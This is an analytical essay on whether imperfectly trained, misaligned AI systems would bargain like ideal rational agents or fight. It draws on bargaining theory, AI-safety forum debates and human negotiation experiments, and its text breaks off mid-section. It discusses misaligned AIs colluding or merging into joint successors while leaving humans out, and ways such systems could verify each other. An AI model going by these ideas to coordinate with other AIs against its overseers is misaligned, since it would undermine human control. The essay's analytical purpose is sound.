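# Whether imperfectly trained AI agents would fall short of ideal rational bargainers

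## What an ideal bargainer is, and why training might not produce one

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Many companies build AI systems, by somewhat different methods, so several misaligned systems with different goals could come to hold power at the same time, though discussions of the danger often picture just one against humanity. These systems could fight over things that more than one of them wants, or make a deal to divide them.

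Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose), gives a reason to expect a deal instead of a fight. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some division of what is in dispute that both would prefer to a fight, and perfectly rational agents should look for it. People often miss it, as strikes, lawsuits and wars show. AI systems acquire their habits through imperfect training, partly on records of human behaviour, and it is an open question whether they would bargain like the agents of the theory or more like people.

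### Two systems and 100 units

Suppose that one misaligned system, A, wants to calculate digits of pi without end, and another, B, wants to cover as much land as it can with sunflowers. Neither goal concerns the other system, but both take land, energy and machinery. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies the theory of war to conflict between AI systems and people, and repeats a standard point in AI safety that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources. Suppose also that A and B are contesting 100 units of resources. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 units by fighting, whatever the outcome.

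A fight is then worth 40 units to each system on average, which is half of 100 minus the 10 units each loses by fighting. This is each system's outside option, meaning what it gets if there is no agreement. Each system gains from any share above 40. A division of 45 for A and 55 for B leaves both better off than a fight would on average, as does every other division between 40–60 and 60–40, excluding those two end points, where one side gains nothing. These divisions form the bargaining range, the set of agreements that every side prefers to its outside option. The range is 20 units wide because the two sides together save 20 units by not fighting. Economists call such a total gain the surplus, most often when they talk about a sale, where buyer and seller divide it through the price. An equal split of the 100 units gives each system 10 units of surplus.

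An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-efficient, if no change could make one side better off without making another worse off. Any division of the full 100 units is efficient, even 90–10. A fight is inefficient because it leaves the winner with 90 and the loser with minus 10, and both would have preferred the same result without the battle. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, uses "conflict" for any inefficient outcome between parties whose interests partly overlap, so a lawsuit or an exhausted fishery counts as well as a war. Efficiency does not determine who gets what. A would like 59–41 and B would like 41–59, but both divisions are efficient, and each side would rather accept the other's choice than fight.

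The example adapts a political science model from Fearon's (1995) *Rationalist Explanations for War*, in which two parties can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight over it. In the general version, A wins with probability p, and fighting costs A and B the fractions c_A and c_B of the prize. A's share in a peaceful agreement can be anywhere from p − c_A to p + c_B. Unequal strength shifts this range but does not eliminate it. If A had an 80 percent chance of victory and each side's costs stayed at 10 units, A's share could be anywhere from 70 to 90 units. Fearon needed three assumptions: there is one true probability of victory, and both sides know that there is; neither side likes gambling for its own sake; and the sides can divide the prize. He thought the last assumption was less restrictive than it looks, since the sides can compensate each other with money or draw lots, as Mafia families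 apparently did with construction contracts.

An ideal rational bargainer is an agent that maximises its own expected payoff, has well-calibrated beliefs, and misses no gain available to all sides. Its expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Its beliefs are well calibrated if, roughly, things it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. The definition doesn't require kindness, so the pi-calculating system could meet it while caring nothing for sunflowers.

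Poor calibration can prevent a deal. If each system believed it had a 75 percent chance of winning, each would value the fight at 65 units and demand at least that much, but there are only 100 units to divide. At these costs, there is no bargaining range once the two systems' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 120 percent.

### When ideal bargainers fail to agree

The definition refers to gains "available to all sides", but a gain can exist in principle and still be out of reach. Fearon asked what could lead rational parties to war when both would prefer some settlement, and he found essentially two mechanisms convincing.

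One reason ideal bargainers might still fight is that one side has private information and a motive to hide it. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and A makes a single demand that B must accept or fight over. A knows the odds of victory but not what a fight would cost B. Judging from similar systems, A puts a 60 percent chance on a cost of 30 and a 40 percent chance on a cost of 10. B will settle for 20 units if its cost is 30 but will hold out for 40 if its cost is 10. A can demand 60 units and be certain to get them. If it demands 80, B will accept only if its cost is 30. Since a fight is worth 40 units to A on average, A's expected payoff from demanding 80 is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64. The larger demand is better for A, but it leads to a fight 40 percent of the time, even though neither side has made a mistake. Fearon proved that under broad conditions the best demand carries some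 risk of war whenever A cannot learn what B knows and A's own costs are not too high.

A could ask B. But if A moderated its demand whenever B claimed it would lose little by fighting, B would make that claim whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing from it. Fearon's historical case is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even if Japan attacked at once, partly because Japan had far better intelligence about the Russian forces than Russia had about the Japanese. Japan would have gained from correcting the Russian estimate, but Russia would not have believed its statements, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Acts such as mobilising troops are more believable because a side that expects to back down will hesitate to take them, but they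 can themselves bring war closer.

The other mechanism is an inability to make credible commitments, meaning promises or threats that others can see the agent will carry out. This can cause war even when the two sides agree on every fact. Suppose that 100 new units arrive in each of three years, that whoever wins a war takes everything from then on, and that each side loses 10 units by fighting. A's chance of winning is 50 percent this year and will be 90 percent from next year. If B fights now, it expects half of 300 less 10, which is 140. If B waits, the most A can offer this year is the whole 100. From next year, B could expect only a tenth of the remaining 200 less 10 from fighting, so A will have no reason to leave it more than 10 units in all. Waiting therefore brings B at most 110, and B attacks. Both sides would have preferred 150 each, since A too expects only 140 from the war. A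 would promise that split, but nothing would hold A to the promise once it had grown stronger.

Powell (2006) traced a family of commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power. Goldstein expects such shifts to be especially pronounced with AI, because AI capabilities can grow quickly and in jumps. He writes about AI systems facing humanity, but his reasoning also applies to two AI systems that improve at different speeds. A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect. If whichever system attacked first won 65 percent of the time, each could expect 55 units from a surprise attack, and no division of 100 units could give both that much. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages explain many wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, he did not find them reasoning that way.

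Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on Fearon's taxonomy and adds another way rational agents can end up in conflict. Each may lock itself into a demand before it knows what the other has committed to.

### A seller, a buyer and two secrets

For ordinary trade, economists have an exact result about what private information costs. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each side has a reservation price, which is the lowest price the seller will accept or the highest the buyer will pay. Each knows its own and regards the other's as a matter of chance. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure whatever can guarantee a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does, provided that certain conditions hold:

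- The two reservation prices are independent of each other, and each can fall anywhere within some interval.
- The two intervals overlap, so neither side can be sure beforehand that a trade makes sense.
- Both sides care about expected money gains and do not mind risk.
- Either side can walk away if it expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider subsidises the trade.

The reason is the same one that frustrated A and B. A seller who admitted to a low reservation price would get a low price, so sellers overstate and buyers understate. A procedure that gave both sides a reason to be honest would have to hand out more money than the trade gains them.

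The conditions matter, because if the seller's reservation price can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 brings about every worthwhile sale. When values are spread over whole intervals, no such solution exists. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out a simple case in which each reservation price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Even under the rules that produce the largest total gain, a sale takes place only if the buyer values the object at least 25 more than the seller does. One way to achieve that gain is for both sides to name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its reservation price plus 25, and the buyer offers two thirds of its own plus about 8. A seller at 40 then asks for about 52 and a buyer at 60 offers about 48, so they don't trade and lose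 a surplus of 20.

With the same numbers, the deal rate, the share of negotiations with a possible gain for both sides that end in agreement, is only 56 percent. Yet the parties capture 84 percent of the surplus, because the sales that fall through are the ones with little to gain. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) still cites the 1983 theorem as the seminal result on how private information obstructs mutually beneficial agreements, in a field with applications from patent portfolios to treaties.

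So a failed deal does not by itself show a flaw in either side. To judge it, an observer has to know what each side knew and what it could commit to. In the 0-to-100 case, an agent that loses a sale with 10 units of surplus may have done nothing wrong, but repeated failures where the surplus is 50 would be hard to excuse. Some behaviour shows a flaw more directly, such as refusing a final offer that beats the outside option when nothing else depends on the refusal, or failing to agree when both sides know all the facts and can make the agreement binding. Falling short of the ideal is not always harmful, however. Two agents that told the truth and split the difference would complete every worthwhile sale, and so would together do better than two ideal bargainers, although each could gain by shading its price.

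### What training selects

Developers do not write the rules of an ideal bargainer into a modern AI system. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and AI agents, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which developers set by gradient descent. The program produces an output, a formula measures how far the output is from what the developers wanted, and the procedure shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of these steps, the program scores well on the formula, but the developers have not specified how it does so. Training usually has three stages.

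In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast body of text written mostly by people. To predict how a haggling scene or a report on a strike will continue, it has to learn how people actually bargain, including their bluffs and grudges. The error formula penalises wrong predictions about the text, regardless of how good the bargaining in it is. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good behaviour, such as helpful answers to questions. If few of the examples involve negotiation, the way the model negotiates comes largely from pretraining or from what it generalises from unrelated tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

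Reinforcement learning seems the training method most likely to produce ideal bargainers, because it can reward payoffs directly, but it still selects whatever scores well against the training partners. In the 100-unit example, suppose a developer trains an agent against partners who give in to a demand of 70 half the time and fight otherwise. Demanding 70 brings 55 units on average and proposing equal shares brings 50, so the agent learns to demand 70. An ideal bargainer would make the same demand because it believed that these partners often yield, and it would ask for less once it met a partner that did not. Training may instead have produced a habit of demanding 70 without that belief, since both kinds of agent score the same as long as the partners stay the same. If two agents with this habit meet, they demand 140 units between them and fight.

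Training may also use the wrong score. Clifton observes that selecting the agents that do best relative to their opponents rewards those that sacrifice some of their own payoff to hurt others. In the example, an agent trained to care only about its lead over the other side would rather fight, with an expected lead of zero, than accept 45 units against the other side's 55. Between two such agents, the bargaining range shrinks from 20 units to a single point, the equal split.

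*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists two biases that models might inherit from people and that are known to impede human negotiation: the mistaken belief that one side can gain only what the other loses, and self-serving judgements of what is fair. It adds that other human habits might make conflict less likely. Some evidence suggests that models of similar ability can come out of training with different social habits. The same paper describes a 2024 experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had groups of language models play a repeated dilemma and let later generations inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude models cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time, GPT-4 groups started at about 70 percent and declined, and Gemini groups often stayed below 60 percent. These models are now old, and the experiment could not show which stage of training made the difference.

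Trained agents would not necessarily bargain badly. Reinforcement learning against many capable partners might remove such habits, which is part of the case for expecting capable systems to settle. It would have to remove four kinds. Stubbornness is holding to a demand when the evidence indicates that a concession would leave the agent better off. Incompatible fairness norms lead agents to reject each other's proposals because they follow different rules for choosing among agreements that would benefit them all, such as equal shares or the largest total. Miscalibrated beliefs about rivals' strength, resolve or reservation prices are held with more or less confidence than the evidence supports. Learned aggression is a tendency to threaten or fight that was rewarded in training. If it has become a preference, such as spite, an agent that starts a destructive fight may be making no mistake by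 its own standards.

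## The argument that capable AI systems would settle rather than fight

Some writers on AI safety expect such flaws to disappear as AI systems become more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that having many equally powerful AI systems with different goals would not by itself keep people safe. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, one of his concerns is that those systems would cooperate well enough to act as one. The blog contrasts this view with the book *Gaming the Future*, which predicts that a variety of AI systems would provide checks and balances like those in the US constitution.

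Yudkowsky meant this as bad news, because AI systems could make peace with each other and leave people out. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares compare humanity to a hen. People who see a farmer take a hen's eggs don't conclude that he would steal from his neighbours, and one AI system could likewise take human property without alarming another. But the prediction that the systems would keep the peace rests on claims about bargaining, which can be judged separately from what would happen to people.

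### From wasted resources to better bargainers

The argument starts from the premise that fighting is wasteful, so there is usually a range of settlements that both sides would prefer to it. A capable system should be able to find one. It should also be able to make a settlement credible in ways that people cannot, by letting others inspect its workings or by rebuilding itself. A habit of fighting when settlement is possible wastes resources, so training will select against the habit, or the system will notice the waste and modify itself. If this is right, flaws in bargaining fade as capability grows.

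Much of the debate took place on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk. One participant claimed that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war, because they would agree on the likely outcome and divide the resources accordingly. Another replied with Fearon's two explanations for war between rational parties, private information and the inability to make commitments, and doubted that intelligence alone would eliminate private information. Most of the proposed tools are meant to remove one or both of these obstacles.

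The starting point also assumes that the two sides are roughly equal in strength. Goldstein leaves very unequal conflicts out of his analysis because the costs of fighting shrink as the gap in power widens, which gives the stronger side little reason to negotiate. If A had a 99 percent chance of beating B and would lose only 1 unit by fighting, it would have no reason to leave B more than 2 of the 100 units. A settlement would still be possible, but B would get little more from it than from a defeat.

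Theory supports the argument when the systems are comparable. In a 2022 analysis, part of a series with Martin and DiGiovanni, Clifton cites a result by Kalai and colleagues about agents that know all the relevant facts, can make commitments conditional on each other's commitments, and can draw lots together. For such agents, any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The result shows that peaceful equilibria exist, but not which one the agents will choose or whether they will all choose the same one.

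### Inspecting the other side's workings

Suppose A and B have agreed to divide the 100 units equally but, as in the earlier first-strike example, a surprise attack would bring the attacker 55 units on average and leave the victim with 25. If both attack at once, each expects 40. Each does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 40 instead of 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two agents who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Yudkowsky has said that he developed his own theory of rational choice partly because he doubted that two perfectly rational beings who knew all about each other would be unable to avoid this outcome.

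The two sides may escape the trap if each can read the other's decision procedure. Game theorists model this by having each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move, and they call a stable pair of such programs a program equilibrium. The simplest peaceful program keeps the peace if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise, so even a trivial difference in the code starts a war.

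In episode 49 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, Caspar Oesterheld discusses his work on a sturdier kind of program, which simulates its opponent. In one version, the program chooses peace 5 percent of the time without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would act against it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but each level has a 5 percent chance of ending the chain, so the chain averages 20 levels. The last level chooses peace, every level above copies it, and both sides get 50. A program that always attacks gets 55 when its opponent doesn't run a simulation and 40 otherwise, for an average of just under 41, so switching to it would lower a side's payoff.

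Real AI systems are not short programs, so proposals for inspecting them are less precise. Clifton suggests that AI systems could copy themselves and let rivals examine the copies until the rivals understood what commitments were in place. Copies could also inspect each other and report back only the facts needed for a deal.

Being able to prove a private fact can be enough to make an agent reveal it. In the earlier example, A didn't know whether a fight would cost B 10 units or 30, and its best demand led to a fight 40 percent of the time. If B can prove its cost, it will do so when the cost is 10, because A will then demand slightly less than 60, which leaves B a little better off than fighting. A can therefore infer from silence that the cost is 30 and demand just under 80, which B will accept. This eliminates fights and raises A's expected payoff from 64 to almost 72. Economists call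 this unravelling. Clifton notes that it fails when proving one fact exposes another. For example, B's strength might come from a secret weapon that A could neutralise if it understood it, so B won't prove its strength by revealing how the weapon works.

B could instead disclose on the condition that A first commits not to use what it learns about the weapon. The two would then settle by a lottery in which B's chance of winning equals its true chance of winning a war. Clifton reports his result with DiGiovanni that agents who can disclose and commit in this way always have an efficient equilibrium available. So if such agents still fail to share what they know, it must be because disclosure is not feasible.

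Sharing source code might well not let AI agents verify each other's intentions. A LessWrong participant objected that an agent could hand over fake code, and that the more advanced two agents were, the harder it would be for either to prove anything to the other. Even an honest copy may reveal little, because a modern AI system contains billions of numbers that people mostly cannot interpret. Goldstein lists this opacity among the reasons people and AI systems might misjudge each other. A very capable AI system might interpret another's numbers better than people can, but nobody has shown that it could do so well enough to stake its survival on the result. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests, as a fallback, that systems could redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy.

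### Building a joint successor

Two AI systems could also avoid the problem of fake code by building a new system while both watch. Wei Dai and Tim Freeman proposed this kind of merger on a mailing list in the 2000s. A later LessWrong discussion described a procedure in which the systems bargain over the design of a joint successor, build it at a site that both monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and shut themselves down. Neither has to prove that it is honest, provided that any cheating along the way would help the other side.

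Scott Alexander called the result a "values handshake" in an otherwise half-serious April Fools' Day post about theology on his blog, Slate Star Codex. In his example, one AI system wants paperclips and another wants thumbtacks, and both know that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They replace themselves with one system that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander argued that this would be better than dividing the territory, since the successor could put each resource to its best use without further trading and would present a united front to any third party. For A and B, it could plant sunflowers on fertile land and put computers in the desert, wherever the border might have been.

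The mix is harder to specify than it sounds. Suppose the successor values digits of pi at 0.6 and sunflowers at 0.4, and a unit of resources produces as much of one as of the other. It will then spend everything on pi, because each unit spent there produces more value to it. B would get nothing, contrary to the deal. One participant in the LessWrong discussions proposed that the two sides bargain over the odds of a lottery that would set the weights. Alternatively, they could write the 60–40 division of resources into the successor's goals.

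The two systems must also be able to write down what they want. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay from the same debate, assumes that superintelligent systems (systems far more capable than any person) could do this even if their goals began as arrays of numbers produced by gradient descent. A critic on LessWrong doubted that a system's goals could always be described so neatly. The reply was that systems whose goals could be isolated would outcompete the rest, because they could merge. That may be true in the long run, but the first powerful systems may have to deal with each other before competition has removed those whose goals can't be isolated.

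The essay concedes that each side might try to sabotage the successor during construction to favour its own goals. It answers that people manage joint projects such as treaties despite similar temptations, and that cryptography might let each side withhold approval until it had checked the successor's goals. The handover is also vulnerable, because if both parents are supposed to shut down at the same moment, the one that waits a second longer no longer faces opposition from the other. Gradual transfer reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

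### Replacing the war with a small or simulated one

Two systems that disagree about who would win could try to find out without a full war. A LessWrong participant proposed that they fight over 1 percent of what is in dispute, or simulate the war, after committing to let the result decide the whole dispute. If the losses from fighting shrank in proportion, A and B would lose 0.2 units between them instead of 20. Each would expect 49.9 units instead of 40, and neither would need to persuade the other that its forecast was right.

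A small or simulated war can replace a real one only if the loser accepts the result, and the loser still has nearly all its forces. Suppose A agrees to a contest with even odds but plans to attack if it loses. If the war would also have even odds, A's chance of ending up with everything is 50 percent from the contest plus half of the remaining 50 percent, or 75 percent. B can foresee this and will refuse to take part unless A can bind itself to accept the result. Clifton makes the same point about two countries that draw lots for a holy site neither will divide.

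The contest also has to resemble the war it replaces. A system with a secret weapon would not want to use it in a trial that its rival could study. A simulation needs accurate data about both sides, which brings back the problem of disclosure. Goldstein adds that a war between AI and humanity would be unprecedented and involve new kinds of weapons, so past wars would be a poor guide to the odds. The same is true of a war between two AI systems. If they built a simulation together, they might argue about its assumptions instead of the odds.

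### Would training and reflection remove the flaws?

These tools only help systems that use them. A stubborn or overconfident system might refuse to let itself be inspected, or insist on 80 percent of the successor's attention. So the argument also depends on its claim that capable systems lose such habits.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that very capable AI systems should come to reason alike, wherever they started, and should find each other easier to predict than people find other people. Biased thinkers make different mistakes about the same reality. But for any combination of situation and goals, some action is most likely to achieve the goals, and systems predict that action more accurately as their reasoning improves.

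The argument is strongest for beliefs about facts. If A thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning and the true figure is 50, better forecasting will bring its estimate closer to 50. The argument is weaker for choices that depend on what another agent will choose. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. If B will insist on 59, A does best to accept 41, and if B will accept 41, A does best to insist on 59. Each demand is the best reply to the other, so even flawless reasoners who agree on the facts of the dispute can't deduce a division from them without a shared rule.

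A second reason, given by a LessWrong participant, is that developers, or competition among systems, will explore a much wider range of minds than biological evolution did, and will select for the ability to coordinate because it is such an advantage. The participant allowed that developers might give up some of this ability for something they valued more. Training can correct a habit that slightly worsens a system's results in each of a million practice negotiations, but it has much less opportunity to correct one that appears only in a confrontation between great powers, which may happen once. A system that reasons about its own habits could fix such a habit before it did any harm, but it would have to recognise the habit as a mistake using judgement produced by the same training.

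Another LessWrong participant thought that talk of perfect superintelligences had become outdated. He argued that assuming flawless play was the only way to say anything definite when nobody knew how such systems would come about. Now that they are likely to descend from language models, he thought it made more sense to ask what bargaining habits language-model training instils. He expected systems about as flawed as a government's defence department, though in different ways. His expectation is a guess, but so is the convergence argument's premise that systems will be close to the ideal by the time it matters.

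The essay treats the exotic tools as plausible but unnecessary. It points out that colonial powers that hated each other still divided other peoples' land between them, because they talked to each other far more often than to the people whose land it was. Ordinary diplomacy might be enough for AI systems too. The analogy is also a warning, since the same powers went on fighting wars with each other.

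### Able to fight before able to prevent a fight

Clifton accepts that AI systems may be much better than people at making commitments and disclosing private information. His doubts are mostly about whether they will have these abilities when they need them.

Caution can put a system at a disadvantage early on, when several systems are growing quickly. Suppose that becoming transparent would slow A's growth enough to cut its chance of winning a war from 50 to 35 percent, while B kept growing at full speed. A's expected payoff from war would drop from 40 units to 25, and its possible share in a peaceful settlement would run from 25 to 45 instead of from 40 to 60. A would give up about 15 units to avoid losing 10 in a war. Both systems might prefer to slow down together, but agreeing to that requires the trust that transparency was supposed to create.

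An AI system might also be able to cripple a power grid or launch an attack long before it could design a complete successor, examine a rival's workings, or reflect on its own thinking well enough to foresee a conflict. Clifton writes that during this period AI systems might not be much better than people at solving problems of information and commitment. They might still have their trained habits, too. People who make the argument usually compare human bargainers with fully mature AI systems and leave out this stage.

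Some limits on verification may remain however capable AI systems become. Clifton imagines AI civilisations in the far future whose willingness to fight depends on too many factors for any short description to capture. To learn how another civilisation would respond to a threat, one might have to simulate it in many situations, which would take great resources. It might also be unable to tell whether the other had disclosed everything. This doubt is the most speculative of the three, but it weakens the hope that the problem will solve itself if the systems survive long enough.

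Conflict may not fall steadily as AI systems become more capable. A system whose threats nobody believes gains little by threatening. If it becomes somewhat better at committing itself, threats become more useful, so it makes more of them and has to carry some out when the other side refuses. Clifton warns that partial progress towards perfect commitment and disclosure could make conflict worse, even if achieving both could remove the problem. Perfect commitment alone would still leave the danger that the two sides commit to incompatible demands.

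### Errors and preferences

The claim that AI systems will drop habits that harm them depends on what counts as harm. An agent that overestimates its strength is making a mistake by its own standards, because the false belief loses it resources it wants, and it would be glad to learn the truth. A spiteful agent, however, is partly aiming to hurt the other side. Convergence in reasoning would not remove that goal, because the convergence argument is only about how well agents pursue the goals they already have.

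Clifton calls such goals conflict-prone preferences. Two extreme examples are pure spite, where an agent cares only about the other side's loss, and unforgivingness, where an agent punishes its rival indefinitely if it doesn't get the settlement it wanted. Two unforgiving agents that want different settlements act as if they had committed to incompatible demands, although neither chose to. He considers these extremes unlikely, but milder versions still leave less room for agreement, which makes other problems more likely to cause a fight. A taste for gambling has the same effect, because it leads an agent to value the uncertain prize of a war above its average value.

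If A and B are spiteful, and each counts a unit gained by the other as half a unit lost to itself, an equal split still beats a fight for both, but the bargaining range shrinks from 20 units to under 7 (about 46.7 to 53.3). Spite also leaves much less room for error, because a deal is now possible only if the two systems' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than about 107 percent, down from 120 percent. Two systems that each put their chances at 54 percent would have no deal that both prefer to fighting.

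Such an agent would have reason to keep its spite even if it could rewrite itself. It would judge the change by its present goals, and a version of itself that no longer minded B's success would do worse by those goals. Spite can also be an advantage in bargaining. If A is spiteful in this way, B is not, and both know it, A will refuse anything below 46.7 units while B will still accept as little as 40. A's share at the middle of the range of acceptable deals then rises from 50 units to about 53. An agent without spite might therefore want to acquire some, or at least appear to have it.

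A joint successor could help here. If A and B merge their goals with equal weights, A's wish to harm B and B's wish to harm A partly cancel. The successor values every unit that either of them would have received, so it has no reason to destroy anything. But A and B have to agree to the merger first, with a bargaining range of 7 units instead of 20.

Some flaws are hard to classify as errors or preferences. Miscalibrated beliefs are errors, but stubbornness is an error if the agent has misjudged how far its rival will bend, and a preference if the agent would rather lose everything than give way. Similarly, an agent may follow a fairness norm because it expects others to do the same, in which case it can change its mind when it sees evidence, or because it cares about fairness for its own sake. The two kinds of agent may refuse exactly the same offers until someone shows them evidence that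 refusing leaves them worse off.

Training could also turn a human bias into an AI system's goal. Clifton points out that AI systems may learn their goals from human behaviour without correcting for its biases, especially where people's choices depend on what they believe about others. For example, someone might turn down a good offer out of a grudge and regret it the next day. A system that learned only from the refusal could mistake the grudge for something the person valued and adopt it as a goal. It would then have no regret to prompt a correction.

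## How human negotiators fail, and whether language models fail the same way

Economists and psychologists have measured some of the habits that AI systems might pick up from human text. People who read the same facts tend to disagree about what is fair, each in their own favour, and many will give up money rather than accept a share they consider unfair. More recently, researchers have tested language models in similar negotiations and compared some of the results with human data.

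### A lawsuit over a motorcycle accident

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed experiments that they and their co-authors had based on a mock lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Two participants, randomly assigned as plaintiff and defendant, receive the same 27 pages of testimony and know that they have the same material. Before negotiating, each privately predicts how much a judge who read the same file awarded the motorcyclist and names a settlement they consider fair.

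In one version of these experiments, participants earned an extra dollar if their prediction came within $5,000 of the judge's award of $30,560 (Autor, 2006, lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). This gave them a reason to be accurate and no reason to bluff, but plaintiffs still predicted awards almost twice as high as defendants did (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1998, *Creating Convergence*). Pairs with very different predictions were also much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

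That link alone does not prove that biased predictions cause disputes, because people who make extreme predictions might also be stubborn and settle less often anyway. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Colin Camerer therefore varied when participants learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their predictions. Those who knew their role from the start settled less often. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the researchers accounted for differences in what the two sides believed. This suggests that reading the file as an interested party pushed the two sides' beliefs apart.

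*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a statistical comparison of the two experiments shifted much of the weight of evidence towards no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success, partly because the self-serving way participants weighed the legal arguments entirely explained the remaining effect. The evidence seems stronger for the direction of the bias than for its size.

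*Creating Convergence* also tested a remedy. Babcock and colleagues had 98 business students bargain in pairs over the lawsuit for points towards their grades. The two sides made sealed bids every five minutes for half an hour and settled at the midpoint if the bids overlapped. Each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes of delay, and the judge's award applied if they never settled. Before bargaining, the students in 23 of the 49 pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case. One of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 9 of the other 26. The exercise cut the average gap between the two sides' predictions from about $21,800 to $4,700 and halved the legal fees.

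Some of this may reflect students doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Still, an earlier experiment found that just telling people about the bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. They expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. A language model can probably describe self-serving bias accurately, since text about it is easy to find, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that capable AI systems would correct their flaws just by knowing about them.

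Experience doesn't seem to remove these biases either. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 American law students, cite earlier findings that lawyers too are overconfident on average and judge fairness in their clients' favour. Babcock and Loewenstein surveyed negotiators for Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards about which other districts they considered comparable to their own, and linked biased comparisons to failed negotiations, though a survey cannot rule out that the negotiators chose their comparisons tactically. In Thompson and Loewenstein's controlled bargaining task (*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, 1992), failure to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money, and strikes lasted longer the more the two sides' judgements of fairness favoured their own positions.

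### How optimism closes the bargaining range

Biased predictions cause disputes because each side compares an offer with what it thinks it would get by refusing. In the earlier example of 100 units, overconfidence ruled out a deal once the two systems' estimates of their own chances added up to more than 120 percent. That limit is one case of a general rule. If A and B put their chances of winning at pA and pB, and fighting costs them the fractions cA and cB of the pie, A won't accept less than pA − cA and B won't accept less than pB − cB. Both demands must fit into one pie, so a deal exists only if

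pA + pB ≤ 1 + cA + cB.

In the example, a fight takes 0.1 of the pie from each side. Two sides that both put their chances of winning at 0.55 can make a deal, because each needs at least 0.45, which leaves 0.1 of the pie to bargain over. If both put their chances at 0.7, each needs at least 0.6 and no deal is possible, even though a fight would waste a fifth of the pie.

The bargaining range shrinks by the amount that the two beliefs together exceed 1. Optimism on one side does no harm if the other side is equally pessimistic, as with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2. More expensive fights also leave room for more optimism. If fighting cost each side 0.3 of the pie, two sides that each put their chances at 0.7 could still make a deal. The waste from real disputes can be large. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* cites a study of asbestos lawsuits in which only 37 cents of every dollar the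 two sides spent reached the plaintiffs.

The same reasoning applies to the mock lawsuit, where the cost of fighting is the legal fees still to come. Each side pays $25,000 in fees if they never settle. In the first round, a plaintiff who expects an award of $50,000 should therefore accept anything above $25,000. A defendant who expects an award of $8,200 should pay up to $33,200, so a deal is possible. After one failed round, each side has only $20,000 in fees left to save. The plaintiff now needs at least $30,000 and the defendant will pay at most $28,200, so no deal is acceptable to both. Their predicted awards differ by $41,800, which was the average gap among the pairs in *Creating Convergence* that never settled. Among those that settled, it was about $6,600.

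If both sides trust their predictions and don't mind risk, a bias too small to prevent a deal at the start can prevent one later, because the longer they hold out, the less they can save by settling.

*Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites several studies that found the same pattern in real lawsuits, where the sides often failed to settle when both were optimistic about winning. Neither side was necessarily biased, since two parties with different private information can both be honestly optimistic. The mock lawsuit rules out this explanation by giving both sides the same file.

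### Refusing a low offer

Some human bargaining failures involve no false beliefs. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues described in 1982, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. When the two play only once, a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this should offer almost nothing. But people often refuse unfair offers, as *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) recounts, and sometimes refuse very generous ones, apparently because these look manipulative.

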